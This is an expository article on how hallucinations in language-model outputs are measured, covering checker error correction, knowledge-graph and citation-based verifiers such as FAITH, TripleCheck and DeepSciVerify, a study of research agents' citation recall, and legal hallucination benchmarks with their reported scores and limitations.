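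The share of supported claims also does not measure what the text leaves out. A model asked for a full report can score 100% by writing one safe sentence, so a test needs a separate measure of completeness.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose a model writes 100 claims, of which 10 are unsupported, and a checker catches 90% of the unsupported claims but wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

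| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unsupported claims | 9 | 1 |
| 90 supported claims | 9 | 81 |

The checker raises 18 flags, half of them false, and overestimates the share of unsupported claims at 18%, when the true figure is 10%.

If we know the checker's error rates, we can correct the total. Let $r$ be the true share of unsupported claims, $s$ the share of those that the checker catches, and $f$ the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. The share it flags is

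$$q = sr + f(1-r), \quad \text{so} \quad r = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Here, $(0.18 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.10$, which is the true figure. We still can't tell from the correction which nine flags are wrong. The correction also requires people to label a sample of claims, and the error rates on that sample have to hold for the text being checked.

False flags matter more as models improve. If only 2 of the 100 claims were unsupported, the same checker would flag about 11.6 claims on average, and 84% of those flags would be false. The measured error rate would fall by only about a third, even though the true rate had fallen by four-fifths.

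Real checkers can be worse than this hypothetical one. When GPT-5 was tested as a judge for the FACTS document benchmark, 60% of its flags were false.

### Checking medical answers against a graph

In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a knowledge graph can be used to check a model's medical answers. In their system, FAITH, GPT-4o turns each answer into triples. FAITH then looks up the two entities of each triple in UMLS, a medical vocabulary with 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relations, and follows the shortest path between them.

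Suppose the path consists of $n$ relations, with $n-1$ other entities between the two in the claim. The claim's score is

$$W = \frac{S}{D}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{u_n} + \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} \frac{\exp(100\,c_j)}{u_j}.$$

$S$ is the average similarity in meaning between the relations on the path and the claim's relation. The number $c_j$ is high if the $j$-th intermediate entity has many important connections, which usually means it is generic. The number $u_j$ measures how closely the path's $j$-th relation is associated with the claim's relation in the graph. If the graph links the two entities directly, the sum is empty and the score is $S \cdot u_1$. Every intermediate entity adds a positive term to $D$, so a long path, or one through generic entities, gives weaker evidence. An answer's score is the average of its claims' scores, and ranges from −1 for contradiction to 1 for strong support.

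The similarity term may be a weak point. Zhou and colleagues included it to separate relations such as "indication" and "contraindication", but methods that represent meaning as numbers often rate opposites as similar because they appear in similar contexts. A false claim that folate deficiency *lowers* homocysteine might therefore get some credit from a path in which folate deficiency raises it.

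To compare FAITH's scores with expert opinion, 20 UK clinicians, each with at least five years of practice, rated the answers to 16 medical questions given by GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and an official answer key. The correlation between their ratings and FAITH's scores was 0.696, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. A traditional measure based on shared wording reached only 0.081, even though it had reference answers to compare with. The result is encouraging, but it is based on only 48 answers, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8.

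FAITH was less reliable at locating errors. The clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each answer they considered not fully factual. FAITH found 59% of these claims, and the clinicians had marked 65% of the claims it picked out. Some of the other 35% may also have been errors, since the clinicians marked only one claim per answer.

#### What the graph doesn't cover

If FAITH can't match one of a claim's entities to the graph, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the average. An answer with ten claims might get a high score based on only six of them. The other four could be about recent discoveries or made up. A drug that doesn't exist has no entry in the graph, so a false claim about it can't lower the score.

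Zhou and colleagues describe this rule as conservative. It avoids penalizing a model for gaps in the graph, but a reader who sees only the average may trust the answer too much. Reporting the share of unverifiable claims next to the score would solve this.

FAITH also depends on the quality of its knowledge graph. With either of two other graphs in place of UMLS, it still ranked the five tested models in the same order, but its performance changed. Removing a fifth of the entities from UMLS worsened FAITH's performance, as did adding false relations.

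Even an imperfect score can help decide when a system should abstain. Withholding the answers with the lowest FAITH scores raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions. This helped more than withholding the answers the model was least certain about.

### Checking against text and a graph together

TripleCheck checks each triple twice, once against the retrieved text and once against a biomedical graph, because a graph alone can't show whether an answer follows from the documents the model received. The two checks give four main labels.

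| | Graph supports the claim | Graph doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text supports it | Fully supported | Supported by text only: perhaps a new finding or a gap in the graph |
| Retrieved text doesn't support it | Supported by graph only: perhaps true, but missing from the model's sources | Unsupported: possibly a hallucination |

TripleCheck adds a warning if either source contradicts the claim. It doesn't rewrite the answer, so the user decides what to do about each label.

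These labels separate factuality from grounding. The claim that B12 deficiency raises homocysteine has no evidence in SciFact's cited abstracts, but TripleCheck found support for it in the graph. González and colleagues report that about 10% of SciFact's unsupported or contradicted claims fell into this "graph only" category. They recommend looking for a better source for such claims instead of calling them false.

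Converting TripleCheck's labels into SciFact's three verdicts made it possible to compare it with other systems. It reached an F1 of 0.70 on SciFact's development set without training on SciFact. Two older, smaller models, also without SciFact training, scored 0.74 and 0.79 on the same set. TripleCheck gives a more detailed explanation than a single verdict, but this test gives no reason to think its verdicts are better.

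The test used SciFact claims, which came from human annotators, so the F1 of 0.70 doesn't show how often any model hallucinates or how well TripleCheck would handle a chatbot's long sentences. The only user feedback came from one biomedical researcher, who reviewed 30 claims, found the separate labels useful and tended to treat the graph as the more objective source. That trust could be misplaced, because the automated process that extracted the graph's relations from papers, patents and clinical trials can misread those texts. Other researchers can't check the graph because it is private.

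### Does the cited paper support the sentence?

When a report has references, the checker can ask the more precise question of whether each cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. Checking that the paper exists isn't enough. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats nonexistent sources and sources that don't support the claim as separate failures.

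*DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) checks in two stages whether a cited paper supports a claim. GPT-5.4 first compares the claim with the paper's abstract. If the result is "support" or "contradict", the system stops. If the result is "not enough information", the system looks for the full paper, picks the two passages closest in meaning to the claim, and gives them to GPT-4 for a final verdict.

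On 91 test claims, the system scored a micro-F1 of 86.7, which here is the percentage of correct verdicts. GPT-4 scored 82.2 with the abstracts alone, a difference of about four claims. The system settled 61 claims from the abstract, and 57 of those verdicts were right. The other 30 went to the second stage. By the researchers' count, using the full text corrected 13 of those verdicts and made 7 correct ones wrong.

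Some of those seven may not be real mistakes. The dataset, SciTance, comes from SciFact, and its labels are based on abstracts. If the evidence is only in the body of the paper, a system that finds it will correctly answer "support", but that answer won't match a label of NEI. A fair test of full-text checking needs labels based on the full text.

DeepSciVerify was designed for reports written by language models, but this test didn't include any. The SciTance claims are sentences in which scientists cited other papers, and GPT-3.5 negated some of them to create contradictions. The 86.7 therefore measures how well the system verifies these claims, and we don't know its error rate on claims that a research agent would write.

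#### The same report under two checkers

Sadeghi and colleagues also measured each model's typical mistakes on 565 claims, using only the abstracts. GPT-5.4 labelled 62% of the supported claims correctly and 33% as "not enough information" (NEI). Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 81% of the supported claims correctly, but it also labelled 34% of the NEI claims as supported.

Suppose a report has 100 cited claims, and the cited abstracts support 90 of them but don't settle the other 10. At these rates, Claude would label about 76 claims as supported and GPT-5.4 between 56 and 58. Used as checkers, Claude would therefore report that about 24% of the claims lack support and GPT-5.4 about 43%, while the true figure is 10%. Scores for two writing models are comparable only if the same checker produced both, and even then the checker may suit one model's style better.

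Access to papers is another limit. DeepSciVerify's search found abstracts for 95% of 412 cited papers but the full text of only 81%. Without the full text, a checker may have to answer "not enough information" (NEI) even if the paper supports the claim.

### How much of a research agent's report has support

In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues published an analysis that used verification to evaluate reports by the three open-source research systems that had ranked highest on a public leaderboard in May. Each system wrote reports on 20 topics. The main measure was *citation recall*, the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite.

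| | Citation recall | Share of errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

The last column suggests that MS-Agent invents less than AI-Q, although citation recall alone would suggest it invents far more. A sentence can fail because nothing the system read supports it, which the researchers call a hallucination. It can also fail because its citation is missing or incomplete, or because the agent relied on notes that had no citation. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited its internal notes instead of the original sources, so a reader couldn't trace a statement even if it had a source.

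Multiplying the share of failed sentences by the share of errors that are hallucinations gives an estimate of how much each system invented. It comes to about 13% of the sentences for AI-Q, 8% for MS-Agent and 88% for TrajectoryKit. The estimate is rough because one sentence can contain several errors. It also counts unsupported sentences as invented, though some of them may be true.

TrajectoryKit ran on gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model than the best ones in the other systems. It often invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them. Yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a separate measure of report quality, so a report can get a high quality score and still contain a lot of invented content.

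#### Where the errors entered

These systems divide the work among several agents. One searches, another writes notes, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, and traced errors in the final report to the agent that introduced them.

Agents that summarised a single document made the fewest mistakes, with errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled items. AI-Q's researcher, which combined several documents into notes, made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences. In one case, a search agent invented a claim and the later agents copied it. A checker that compared the final report only with the notes would have approved that claim.

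Two changes to AI-Q each raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points in a test on 50 topics, from 64.5% to roughly 70%, without lowering report quality. One replaced the researcher's notes with passages from the sources, and the other was an instruction to the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. However, the standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so the published figures don't rule out chance.

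GPT-5 mini's labels also contain some errors, and the study excluded tables. The figures shouldn't be applied to leading commercial products, because none of the three systems is one.

### When checking counts towards the score

*KGARevion*, the biomedical agent that writes triples from memory, checks those triples but is evaluated only on its final answers. The checker is a language model trained on a knowledge graph to label triples true or false. The agent removes triples labeled false and tries to revise them, but it keeps any triple whose entities it can't find in the graph, so a triple about an invented disease would pass.

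The evaluation used the accuracy of answers to medical questions. These are averages across seven multiple-choice datasets, calculated from the published results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 52% |
| With its own triples, unchecked | 49% |
| With the filter | 53% |
| With the filter and one round of revision | 58% |

The unchecked triples made the answers slightly worse, which suggests that some were false or distracting. The filter more than made up for the loss, but the results don't show how many false triples the model wrote, how many the filter caught, or how many remained when the model answered correctly. A model can pick the right option for a bad reason, so higher accuracy is only indirect evidence of fewer hallucinations.

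Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* directly penalizes hallucinations. Agents complete 120 legal tasks, such as reviewing the contracts in a company acquisition, and three language models judge the resulting documents. A document gets credit from a judge only if it meets every criterion for the task. It gets no credit if it contains a *material* hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. The judges look for hallucinations by comparing the document with the task's source files.

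The first version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), had no such rule. It used only the criteria, so a document could include everything the task required, add an invented clause, and still pass. Results from November 2026 show why the new rule matters:

| | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
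| Muse Wonder | 95.1% | 0.89 | 10.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria but averaged more than one material hallucination per task. GPT-6 Astra had almost none, but its score is nearly the same because it missed more criteria. A lawyer would want to know which of these problems to expect, but can't tell from the score alone. Under the strict rule, a document also scores zero whether it has one material hallucination or ten.

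Counts like these depend on what the judges can detect. *Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection* inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and tested several automated checkers. The best one reliably found citations to cases that don't exist, but it did poorly on misquotations and on real cases that the brief misrepresented.
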